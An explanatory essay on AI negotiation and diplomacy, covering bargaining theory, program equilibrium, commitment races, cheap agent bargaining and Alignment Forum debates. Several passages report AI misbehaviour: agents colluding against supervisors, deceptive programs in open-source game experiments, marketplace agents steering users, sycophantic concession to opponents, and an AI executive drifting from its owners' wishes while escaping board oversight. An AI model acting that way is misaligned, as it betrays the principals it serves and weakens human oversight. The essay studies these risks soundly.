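# Will AI Systems Become Better Negotiators and Diplomats Than Humans?

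## What it means to negotiate well

In a negotiation, parties with different aims look for an agreement that each of them prefers to having none. People negotiate over wages, house prices, mergers and ceasefires. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now negotiate too, by writing and answering offers. Researchers call such a system an agent when it takes actions over many steps. They use the term principal for the person, firm or state that a negotiator represents. Whether AI agents will become better negotiators than people depends on how the technology develops and on what "better" means. A negotiator can be better in at least five ways, and improving in one can make it worse in another.

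### A job offer worth 10 points, or 14

Suppose an employer and a job candidate are negotiating salary and whether the candidate can work from home. Points measure how much each side values an outcome. Salary accounts for 10 points, and each point the candidate gains is one the employer loses. Remote work gives the candidate 6 points and takes 2 points from the employer. If the talks fail, both sides get zero.

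Suppose the candidate and the employer negotiate only salary. They may settle at 5 points each, or the candidate may get 8 and leave the employer 2, but the total is always 10. Now they add remote work, which gives the candidate 6 points and takes 2 from the employer, raising the total to 14. The employer has no reason to accept that loss without something in return. Starting from the even split, the candidate therefore gives back 4 of the 5 salary points and ends with 1 + 6 = 7. The employer ends with 9 − 2 = 7, so each is 2 points better off than with salary alone.

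| Deal | Candidate | Employer | Joint points | Candidate × employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary 5, no remote work | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Salary 8, no remote work | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Salary 1, no remote work | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Salary 0, remote work | 6 | 8 | 14 | 48 |
| Salary 1, remote work | 7 | 7 | 14 | 49 |
| Salary 3, remote work | 9 | 5 | 14 | 45 |

Most of the field's terms describe some part of this table. A party's outside option is the best it can get if the talks fail. Business schools call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Here both outside options are zero. The reservation price is the worst price that a party would accept rather than walk away. The employer would go up to 10 salary points without remote work and up to 8 with it. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to walking away. *PieArena* (Zhu,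 Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests built from business-school cases, defines a party's surplus as *u* − *b*, where *u* is the deal's worth to that party and *b* is the worth of its outside option. It defines the joint surplus as the sum of all parties' surpluses, and a party's share as its own surplus divided by the joint surplus.

Value creation means making the joint surplus larger, usually by trading issues that the parties value differently, as the candidate did with salary and remote work. Value claiming means taking a larger share of that surplus. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change to it would help one party without hurting another. The 5–5 salary deal is not Pareto-efficient, since 7–7 was available. But a Pareto-efficient deal does not always have the largest total. A deal with a salary of 1 and no remote work gives the employer 9 points and the candidate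 1, for a total of 10. Adding remote work would take 2 points from the employer, and the candidate has only 1 salary point to give back, so the deal can't be improved for the candidate without hurting the employer. An employer strong enough to dictate terms may therefore choose this Pareto-efficient deal, even though its total is 4 points lower than that of the 7–7 deal.

### Dividing the gain

Every deal with remote work and a salary between 0 and 8 produces the same 14 points, so the total does not determine how the two sides should divide them. *The Bargaining Problem*, a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, lists four conditions that a reasonable division should meet. It should be Pareto-efficient, and it should treat the two sides alike if their positions are alike. Counting one side's points in different units should not change it, and neither should removing deals that the two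 sides would not have chosen. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options.

In the example, a salary of *x* with remote work gives the candidate *x* + 6 and the employer 8 − *x*. The product is 49 − (*x* − 1)², which is largest when *x* is 1, the 7–7 deal. Without remote work the product never exceeds 25. The example also meets the condition about units, because if the candidate's points all counted double, every product in the table would double and the same deal would still have the largest. Adding the two people's points into a joint total, however, makes sense only if both use a common scale, such as money, and the total of 14 in this example assumes that they do.

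Outside options move the Nash solution even when nobody bargains any better. If the candidate has a rival offer worth 4 points, the product becomes (*x* + 2)(8 − *x*), which peaks at a salary of 3. The candidate then leaves with 9 points and the employer with 5. The joint surplus shrinks from 14 to 10 because the candidate could get 4 of those points elsewhere. Any fair comparison of two negotiators has to give them the same outside options, so that a strong position isn't mistaken for skill.

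Nash's theory assumes two highly rational people who are "equal in bargaining skill" and have full knowledge of each other's preferences. This makes 7–7 a useful baseline, and a negotiator who regularly gets more than 7 from the same position must be exploiting something the theory leaves out.

Usually that something is private information, which one party knows and the other does not. The candidate cannot look up what remote work costs the employer. If the employer claims the cost is 4 when it is really 2, the full deal appears to be worth 12, and an even split gives the candidate remote work and no salary points. The candidate believes that both sides got 6, but the employer really got 8. The lie moved one point from the candidate to the employer without adding any value to the deal. A bigger lie would have backfired. If the employer had claimed a cost of 7, the candidate would have concluded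 that remote work was not worth including, and they would have split the salary points evenly, leaving the employer with 5.

### Five meanings of "better"

In the simplest sense, negotiating well means winning a larger share. A candidate's agent that wins 9 of the 14 points has done better than one that wins 7, and this is normally what a principal hopes to pay for. But the share won is a poor measure of what negotiators add to the world, because each extra point comes from the other side. If candidates and employers all hire agents that are better by the same amount, the gains cancel out.

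Making the joint surplus larger is different from claiming a larger share of it, and the two can conflict. A candidate who haggles over salary alone and wins 8 to 2 gets more than one who discovers the remote-work trade and splits the surplus evenly. To the principal, then, the less productive negotiator looks like the better one. Yet remote work at a salary of 4 would have given the hard bargainer 10 points and the employer 4, which is 2 more for each of them. To find that deal, one side has to ask what else the other cares about and get a roughly true answer.

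Negotiating well also means recognizing which deals should close. Suppose the candidate's rival offer is worth 12 points. Salary alone can never match it, so an agent that discusses only salary will reach an impasse, meaning the talks end without a deal. Yet remote work with a salary of 7 would give the candidate 13 and leave the employer 1, so this deal should have closed. If the rival offer is worth 15, no agreement can match it and the right outcome is a polite refusal. Counting signed deals would reward an agent for agreeing when it should have refused. Zhu and colleagues suspect a "deal-closing bias" in some language models, which occasionally accepted terms worse than their outside options.

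A negotiator also has to pursue what the principal wants. Suppose the candidate's agent mistakes remote work for a minor perk worth 1 point. Because the employer would lose 2 points by granting it, the agent drops the subject and secures half the salary range. The agent judges this a good result, but the principal gets 5 points when 7 were available and may never find out. Better bargaining technique would not have helped, because the agent misunderstood the principal's priorities before the first offer. Asking people for their point values would not fully solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues observe that people often have trouble stating such values and that they consider some trade-offs, such as money against safety, taboo. The agent also has to respect the principal's wishes about how it negotiates. A principal may want a reservation price kept secret, or may not want anyone lying in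 their name.

Finally, an agreement has to hold up after the talks end. The employer who overstated the cost of remote work gained 8 points, but a new hire who finds this out may leave within the year, or may stay and believe nothing the employer says at the next pay review. Most tests score the deal when it is signed, so they count the 8 points but not a later resignation. Protecting a reputation may also conflict with winning a larger share. When Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate against each other, the side with the better reputation score tended to get the smaller share.

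### What diplomacy adds

A diplomat needs to be good in all of these ways, and the job then adds difficulties that a salary negotiation mostly lacks.

Diplomats act on instructions from a government, which limit the trades they can make. An envoy whose ministry allows talks on tariffs but forbids any mention of fishing rights has no authority to sign a deal that covers both, even if it would benefit both sides. Much of a diplomat's work is therefore persuading their own side, before and after the talks. Woodrow Wilson negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in person, but the United States Senate refused to ratify it.

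Another is the number of parties. Two parties can only reach a deal or fail to, but among three, any two can settle without the third. Suppose three states can share 15 points if they all cooperate, while any two can secure 12 without the third. An equal split gives each state 5, so any pair holds 10 between them and could get 12 by dropping the third. If that pair splits the 12 equally, the excluded state can offer one of them more than its 6 points, and the new partnership can be broken up in the same way. No division of the 15 points prevents this, because giving every pair at least 12 would take 18. Holding a coalition together under these conditions is a separate skill that a two-party salary negotiation cannot test.

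Diplomats also deal with the same counterparts for years, on many subjects, and often no court can enforce their agreements. The job offer shows why enforcement matters. In the 7–7 deal, the candidate accepted a low salary in exchange for remote work. Once the contract fixes the salary, the employer could order everyone back to the office, raising its own score to 9 and cutting the candidate's to 1. An enforceable contract would let the candidate sue. Without one, a candidate who foresees the order will refuse the trade and hold out for salary, leaving both sides with 5 points. They lack commitment, meaning a promise or threat that the other side has reason to believe the speaker will carry out. States often have to create commitment themselves by designing agreements that each government will find it worthwhile to keep.

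### Task skill and bargaining skill

Negotiation differs in kind from the work AI systems are best known for. Task skill here means the ability to complete a defined piece of work whose result someone can judge without another party's consent. Bargaining skill is the ability to reach agreements with parties who have their own aims, while securing good terms and large joint gains.

AI systems' skill at tasks has risen very fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this skill by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public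 models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the exact hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the human timings behind METR's measure and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Also in November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

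A negotiator with a strong case still needs the other side to agree. A job candidate may have an unanswerable case for remote work, but the employer may have a better applicant waiting or may not believe the candidate. By contrast, programs with no stake in the answer can check a mathematical proof, and for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the checking took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of volunteers compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the intended statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

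Bargaining skill is hard to measure because every score depends on the opponent as well as the agent. The same agent, making the same opening offer, might get 9 points from a timid employer and 5 from a stubborn one. Researchers handle this in two main ways. In cross-play, different models face each other, and averaging over many opponents gives some idea of which models claim more. In self-play, the same model takes every side. Either test may also give a model scaffolding, meaning added prompts and program steps that help it track the talks and plan its offers. The score then measures the model and scaffolding together. Self-play is inexpensive and popular, but it cannot detect skill at claiming a larger share. A model that bargains against itself in both roles takes half of the joint surplus on average, however well or badly it bargains, so the only informative results are the size of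 that surplus and which deals the model closes or misses.

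## What bargaining theory says skill can and cannot achieve

Two negotiators can reason perfectly and still miss a deal that would have helped them both. The two main causes, private information and an inability to commit, were both present in the job offer, and neither goes away when both sides bargain better. Economists and political scientists have worked out how much even ideal bargainers lose because of these obstacles. Their results help show what AI agents would have to change, beyond arguing more skilfully, to reach more agreements.

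### A sale between two ideal bargainers

When a buyer values an object more than its seller does, a sale at any price between their two values benefits both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that, under certain assumptions, no bargaining rules can make that sale happen every time. They assumed that each side knows its own value but knows the other's only as an independent random draw from a known range. The two ranges overlap, and every value in each is possible. Both sides care only about their average gain in money, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money.

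Even a perfectly discreet mediator would not help. Suppose some elaborate procedure of offers and counteroffers produced every worthwhile sale. A mediator could then ask each side for its true value in confidence, work out how each would have played the procedure, and carry out the result. Neither side would gain by lying to the mediator, because that would amount to playing the original procedure badly. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to consider mediators who can count on honest answers, and they showed that no such mediator can arrange every worthwhile sale.

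Getting a buyer and seller to report their values honestly can require outside money. A buyer who will pay more after admitting to a high value has a reason to understate it. A mediator could remove that reason by charging the buyer the value the seller reports and paying the seller the value the buyer reports. Neither side's report would then affect its own price, so both could safely tell the truth. But if the object is worth $50 to the seller and $80 to the buyer, the buyer pays $50, the seller receives $80, and somebody else has to supply the remaining $30.

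In the standard example, the object's value to each side is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which can stand for $0 and $100. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple game for this case, in which the buyer and seller each write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two prices. Otherwise, the seller keeps the object.

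If both sides named their true values, every worthwhile sale would go through, but each side can gain by misstating its value. Against an honest seller, a buyer who values the object at $90 does best to offer $60. This loses some sales but raises the buyer's average gain from about $20 to $27. The seller has the same reason to ask too much. Let *c* be the object's value to the seller and *v* its value to the buyer, both in hundreds of dollars. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by switching, in which the seller asks ⅔*c* + ¼ and the buyer offers ⅔*v* + 1/12. With these strategies, a sale happens only when *v* − *c* is at least ¼, or $25.

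A seller who values the item at $50 therefore asks $58.33. A buyer who values it at $70 offers $55, so they don't trade and miss a joint gain of $20. A buyer who values it at $80 offers $61.67, and the two trade at $60.

A positive gap of size *x* between the two values occurs with density 1 − *x*, so trading at every positive gap would bring an average gain of ∫ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Trading only at gaps of ¼ or more brings 9/64, about 84% of that. The pair misses 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no bargaining game can do better in this example. The subsidy needed to make every worthwhile sale happen is 1/6 on average, as much as all the gains from trade.

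So perfect skill gets this pair to 84%, while two people who told the truth would get 100%. Real negotiators may fall well short of 84% because they misjudge the odds or give up early, and better agents could recover that loss. But an agent that shades its offers on behalf of someone who would have been honest lowers the total. A fair test has to allow for private information, as the benchmark in one supply-chain experiment with AI agents does.

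The 84% figure is specific to this example. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 closes every worthwhile sale, though even a small chance of values in between brings the problem back. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have and whether or not they own the object. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped that assumption and found that fully efficient trade is often possible.

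### Why rational states fight

War presents the same puzzle. Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so some settlement should leave both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two states dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, which would cost each of them $20. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each side, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If state A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *a* and *b* as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This zone of possible agreement widens as the costs of war rise.

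Fearon offers three explanations for why rational leaders might still fail to reach a deal. The first is that they have private information and a reason to misstate it. If both states feel certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can satisfy them both. They can't both be right, and sharing what they know would reveal a deal both could accept. But a state that seems stronger gets a better offer, so its rival discounts what it says. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

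Under these conditions, even an excellent negotiator may choose to risk a war. Suppose the first state in the $100 dispute does not know whether fighting would cost its rival $20 or $40. A demand for $70 is safe, because even a rival whose cost is $20 would settle for the remaining $30. A demand for $90 works only if the rival's cost is $40. If the rival refuses, the two states fight, and the first state can expect $30 from the war. If it thinks the higher cost is 75% likely, demanding $90 brings it 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = $75 on average. That is more than the safe $70, so it demands $90 and accepts a 25% chance of war.

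Two states may go to war because they can't commit to a deal, even when neither has any secrets. Suppose they will divide $100 this year and another $100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. One state is declining, so its chance of winning a war falls from 80% this year to 20% next year. War again costs each side $20. Attacking now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = $140 to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most $100 this year and nothing next year, when fighting would be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 20 = $0, so it attacks. Both would do better if the rising state could commit to giving the declining state $75 each year. The declining state would get $150, and the rising state would get $50 instead of the $20 it expects from war. But both know that the rising state would have every reason to break that promise next year.

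A large advantage in striking first has a similar effect. If striking first raised a state's chance of winning the original $100 from 50% to 75%, each side would expect $55 from doing so, and no split of $100 gives both that much.

The last explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne, and the dispute over it set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon considers this the weakest of the three explanations, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When leaders can't make such trades, domestic politics is usually the reason. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because rivals could draw lots for a throne if each trusted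 the other to accept losing.

All three explanations assume that leaders make no mistakes. Fearon separately discusses the case in which analysts have the same facts but reach different conclusions because the problem is too complex for them. Better reasoning should help in that case, but an AI agent needs more than good judgement to overcome the other obstacles.

### Searching for trades and proving claims

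Computer search helps most in disputes that seem to have only one issue. Ten issues with five options each make nearly ten million possible packages, far too many for people to discuss, but a computer can score all of them if it knows what each side values. That information is hard to get, because a job candidate who admits that remote work is worth 6 points to her also tells the employer how much salary it can ask her to give up in return. Finding a package also doesn't make it acceptable at home. Letting two kings take turns on the Spanish throne was an easy idea to think of, but Fearon notes that it would have broken too many conventions to work.

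Verified disclosure addresses the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem more directly, since the theorem assumes that neither side can check the other's value. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, suggest that two parties could commit their agents in advance to ask every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers. A job applicant could then find out about maternity leave without revealing their interest to the employer. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs can go further by proving a statement, such as that a buyer has enough money for a house, without revealing anything else.

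Such methods can confirm a bank balance or a signed rival offer, but not how badly someone wants the house, because no record of that exists. An AI mediator that only asks both sides in confidence doesn't help, since the theorem already allows for a perfect mediator. And a buyer who proves the house is worth $80 to them gives the seller a reason to ask for $79.

Some secrets also lose their value once the other side knows them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan's leaders had a much better idea than Russia's of how well the Japanese army would fight. Explaining how they planned to win might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but it would also have made Japan less likely to win. A machine that studied both sides' war plans and reported only the odds would avoid this problem, if each state were willing to give its plans to a machine that its enemy also trusted.

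### Programs that read each other

An AI agent might be able to prove how it will decide, which a human negotiator can't do. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two rational players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

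*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game so that each player submits a computer program, and the programs can read each other before choosing. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each program finds that the texts match and cooperates, so both players get 3 points. If one player secretly switches to a program that always defects, the texts no longer match, so the other program defects too and the player who switched gets 1 point instead of 3. Any other change to the text also makes the other program defect, so no alternative earns more than 1, and neither player has a reason to switch. The players can therefore cooperate in a single meeting with no court to enforce their cooperation.

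Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. Readable programs can therefore enforce a deal, but the players still face the original bargaining problem of agreeing on which deal to write into them.

Matching text is also fragile, because one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that instead look for a proof that the other will cooperate. These programs can cooperate with programs whose code differs from their own, and they never cooperate with a defector. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that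 searches for proofs up to a fixed length and defects if it finds none. Two copies of this version cooperate if the length limit is high enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under this theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true.

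Programs could instead predict each other by simulation, though two programs that simply simulate each other may never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that simulation without a shared source of random numbers cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

Real agents are much harder to read than these short programs. Duclaux and colleagues point out that outsiders can often question a deployed model but cannot see its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They extended the theory to programs with only partial information about each other, and in their prisoner's dilemma experiments more transparency sustained more cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes that language models read each other's code and estimate what it will do, which gives up the certainty of a proof. Sistla and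 Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play such games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, and deceptive programs appeared alongside cooperative ones, so publishing the code does not guarantee honest dealing if the reader can be fooled.

Too much cooperation could also be a problem. Duclaux and colleagues mainly worry that agents might use what they know about each other to collude against the people supervising them. A principal wants an agent that can reach a deal with the other side's agent, but not one that would rather please that agent than serve the principal.

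### Binding promises and the race to make them

Software can enforce some promises without anyone having to read an agent's code. An escrow program, for example, can hold a buyer's money until the carrier confirms delivery. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, expects automated escrow and reputation systems to replace many costly legal battles. But Krier also concedes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it.

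In the two-year dispute, the rising state could offer all of this year's $100 and place $50 of next year's money in escrow. This would give the declining state $150 and remove its reason to attack, but escrow would fail if the rising state could later use its new strength to seize the deposit. AI may make such shifts in power more dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that Fearon's mechanisms, especially commitment problems, add to the risk of pre-emptive war as states compete to develop AI.

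Being better able to make binding commitments can also destroy a deal. In the $100 dispute, a state that irrevocably binds itself to accept nothing below $69 leaves its rival to choose between $31 and a war worth $30. Whichever state does this first takes almost the whole gain from avoiding war, but if both bind themselves to demand even $51, they are certain to fight. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that the advantage of going first will lead AI systems to commit before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other. To show that they need not be greedy to end up in conflict, Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each resolved to punish bullying but have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand.

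One defence is to accept an unfair demand only some of the time. Suppose a state thinks $50 is fair, its rival demands $60, and a fight would leave the rival with $30. If the state gives in with a probability just under two-thirds and otherwise fights, the rival gets slightly less than ⅔ × 60 + ⅓ × 30 = $50 on average. A calculating rival would do better to ask for $50. But a rival that sincerely believes $60 is fair may insist, and then the two fight about a third of the time. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid commitment races. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the narrower claim that the proposed method might stop small conflicts between commitments from ending in disaster.

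### Bargaining over smoke and traffic

The parties in these examples are already negotiating, but many useful negotiations never start. Suppose a factory's smoke does $30 of damage to each of 1,000 neighbours, and a filter would cost $20,000. The neighbours could buy the filter for $20 each, and each would be $10 better off. But if joining the talks takes an hour that each of them values at $15, they will put up with the smoke. An agent that does the same work for $1 per neighbour would make the deal worthwhile.

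Economists call such expenses transaction costs. Hovenkamp (2023) explains that Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost*, identified bargaining costs as the main obstacle to moving resources to where they are most useful, and that Coase thought these costs made the legal system important. Shahidi and colleagues use the phrase "Coasean singularity" for the possibility that AI agents will cut these costs dramatically. An agent can hold many negotiations at once, and could start looking for a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

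Krier imagines people using such agents to settle matters that governments now regulate. A delivery truck's agent would see what the residents of a street want in return for putting up with the truck's fumes, and would pay them or take another route. If a factory planned to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price. The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a small planned experiment that may show how some of this works in practice. Personal agents would help negotiate community decisions in a temporary community.

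People still bargain strategically when talks are cheaper. Each of the factory's neighbours would most like the other 999 to pay for the filter. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, each has a reason to hold out for more. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which owners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software uses these figures to offer everyone the same payment. Krier says that this makes honesty the best policy, but an owner whose figure sets the common payment can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000, and the developer can afford $200,000. If all three answer honestly, each gets $50,000. If the third owner claims to need $60,000, the developer can still afford the deal and each gets $60,000. Like the seller who asks too much, the third owner risks losing the deal. Krier would also tax owners on the prices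 they name, which makes exaggeration more expensive but requires somebody to set and collect the tax.

People may also disagree about how much harm they are bargaining over. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) argues that Coasean bargaining falters under this kind of uncertainty, and proposes payments that depend on outcomes everyone can later observe.

Some transaction costs are useful. When applying for a job takes an evening, an application is evidence that the candidate is interested. Once agents can send hundreds, employers have more applications to read, and each is weaker evidence of interest. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by restoring costs, such as a fee for each post. They also expect some firms to make their prices harder to compare, and some consumers' agents to withhold information to get a better price. Patience may bring no lasting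 advantage, because buyers and sellers will soon both have tireless agents.

Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents supplied by a marketplace may steer users towards deals that suit the marketplace. Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis of a profit-maximizing broker gives an idea of the possible damage. If the broker controls all trade between their buyer and seller, it arranges a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ½. The total gain falls to 1/12, half of what was available, and the broker keeps half of the 1/12.

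Unequal wealth would remain a problem even if bargaining cost nothing and everyone were honest. A family with an asthmatic child may need clean air far more than a delivery firm needs a shortcut, but be able to pay only a few dollars for it. The outcome then depends heavily on who holds the right initially, which determines whether the firm must buy the family's consent or the family must pay the firm to stay away. Krier would use prices for commercial matters such as delivery routes, and give everyone an equal vote on fundamental community values. The family's street could plausibly fall under either heading, and the firm and the family would have opposing interests in the choice.

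## Forecasts that AI will bargain well, and reasons it might lag

Bargaining theory describes what ideal negotiators could achieve, but it does not predict how close AI systems will come to this. Some forecasters expect bargaining skill to arrive along with general intelligence, so an AI that can prove hard theorems could also work out a good treaty. Others think bargaining skill could lag for years, or that it will arrive but benefit the wrong side.

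### Christiano and Critch on aligned negotiators

Researchers set out much of this disagreement in 2020 and 2021 in comment threads on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety website. They call an AI system aligned with a person if it tries to do what that person wants. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) argued that aligning individual systems would generally do little to prevent human extinction, because much of the danger lies in interactions among many AIs and many people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that aligned systems could "help us negotiate or draft agreements", that firms and governments could use them much as they use other tools, and that AIs representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies.

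Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful agent would not automatically make society safer and might hasten a disaster. Critch thought the agents also have to be transparent and visibly fair, or people will fight over what they are doing and whom they favour. Christiano did not think alignment was enough either, and ranked making AI better at guiding society among the most important research outside alignment.

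In March 2021, Critch illustrated the worry with a story called the Production Web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies start using AI assistants that can do a manager's job, and eventually a chief executive's. The more automated companies close deals faster and on more creative terms, so the others have to follow. Soon they trade mainly with each other, too quickly for regulators to keep track. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. Even the boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. In the end, the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

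The companies in this story are excellent negotiators, but they never agree to limit the competition between them. Critch attributed this to simple goals, such as production, being easier to bargain over than complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Two firms can quickly settle the price of steel, but to agree on how much human oversight each will keep, they would first have to define oversight and then find a way to check it.

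Christiano asked why an AI chief executive that was working for its shareholders wouldn't warn the board. Critch replied that the board would already have told it to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board would prefer that all boards keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one to keep them. Christiano considers an AI plainly misaligned if it keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want, so he sees Critch's story as a failure of alignment.

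Christiano agreed that alignment does not automatically make a system successful at bargaining. But he expected reasonably aligned AIs to face much the same coordination problems as people, and thought improving existing institutions would generally help more than research on how AIs interact. Critch thought humanity was on track to fail at this bargaining without significant new work, especially on fairness and transparency. He gave smart contracts, programs that carry out agreements automatically, as an example of a technical idea that had already changed how people cooperate.

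Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested that people could leave the problem to the first aligned AIs. Even if those AIs cooperated poorly, they could design better cooperators. They would also have a reason to become more cooperative if they saw even a small chance that other AIs would do the same.

### Shulman on powerful states

Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that a handful of governments could strike the bargain that Critch's companies fail to reach. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's output of over $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than preventing human extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war with each other. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders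 would learn that an uncontrolled race was likely to kill them along with everyone else. Shulman expected them to respond as they had to nuclear weapons rather than to climate change. The bargain could fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competition between two or more cultures this century would erode their control over AI until humanity died out. Shulman granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

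Another participant in the discussion described how honest AI advisers could cause a war. Leaders hand military decisions to AIs they wrongly believe are competent. The AIs sincerely recommend automatic threats of retaliation, both sides adopt them, and a crisis sets them off before anyone can intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would give so much power to such incompetent systems, and expected any AI that powerful to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. The reply was that leaders might see an AI beat people in many other fields and assume it must also be better at this one. That assumption is dangerous if bargaining skill lags behind task skill.

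None of the three thinks alignment guarantees good bargaining. Their remaining disagreements are about competition and timing. Christiano thinks looking after human interests costs a company very little. Christiano estimated that if the average investor saves 99% of their income and a more humane one saves 95%, the humane investor's share of the world falls by only about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. Critch thinks small advantages add up, and that each step will be too minor for world leaders to meet about. Critch was less convincing on why the companies' AIs would cooperate across borders better than governments do. Christiano pointed out that an American firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose business to firms that sold theirs.

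Shulman and Critch also disagree about when the hard bargaining will happen. Shulman expects the most important coordination problems to come early, between the people developing AI, and thinks that smart aligned systems can do the later research on cooperation. Critch wants that research done first. In Shulman's argument, governments would have a strong motive for a deal and the power to enforce it at home. But each would still need to know that the other was complying, and even an honest adviser to the US government couldn't confirm what a data centre in China was doing.

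### What training rewards

AI might lag at bargaining because of how developers train it. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers have it attempt many problems and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. This works best when a program can mark each attempt quickly and correctly. Programs can test code and check formal proofs, so a model can practise these skills on a huge scale.

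A deal is much harder to grade. Suppose a model negotiates the job offer for the candidate and gets 6 points. That is a poor result if the employer would have accepted a deal worth 9 to the candidate, but it may be the best available if the employer has another good applicant. The employer has no reason to reveal which is the case, even afterwards. And if the employer later cancels remote work, that happens too late to affect the model's training.

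Chatbots also learn from people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them or give them what they asked for. This makes them pleasant assistants, but in a negotiation the person typing may be on the other side. An employer who tells a candidate's agent that money is tight and asks it to be reasonable is making the kind of request the model has learned to grant.

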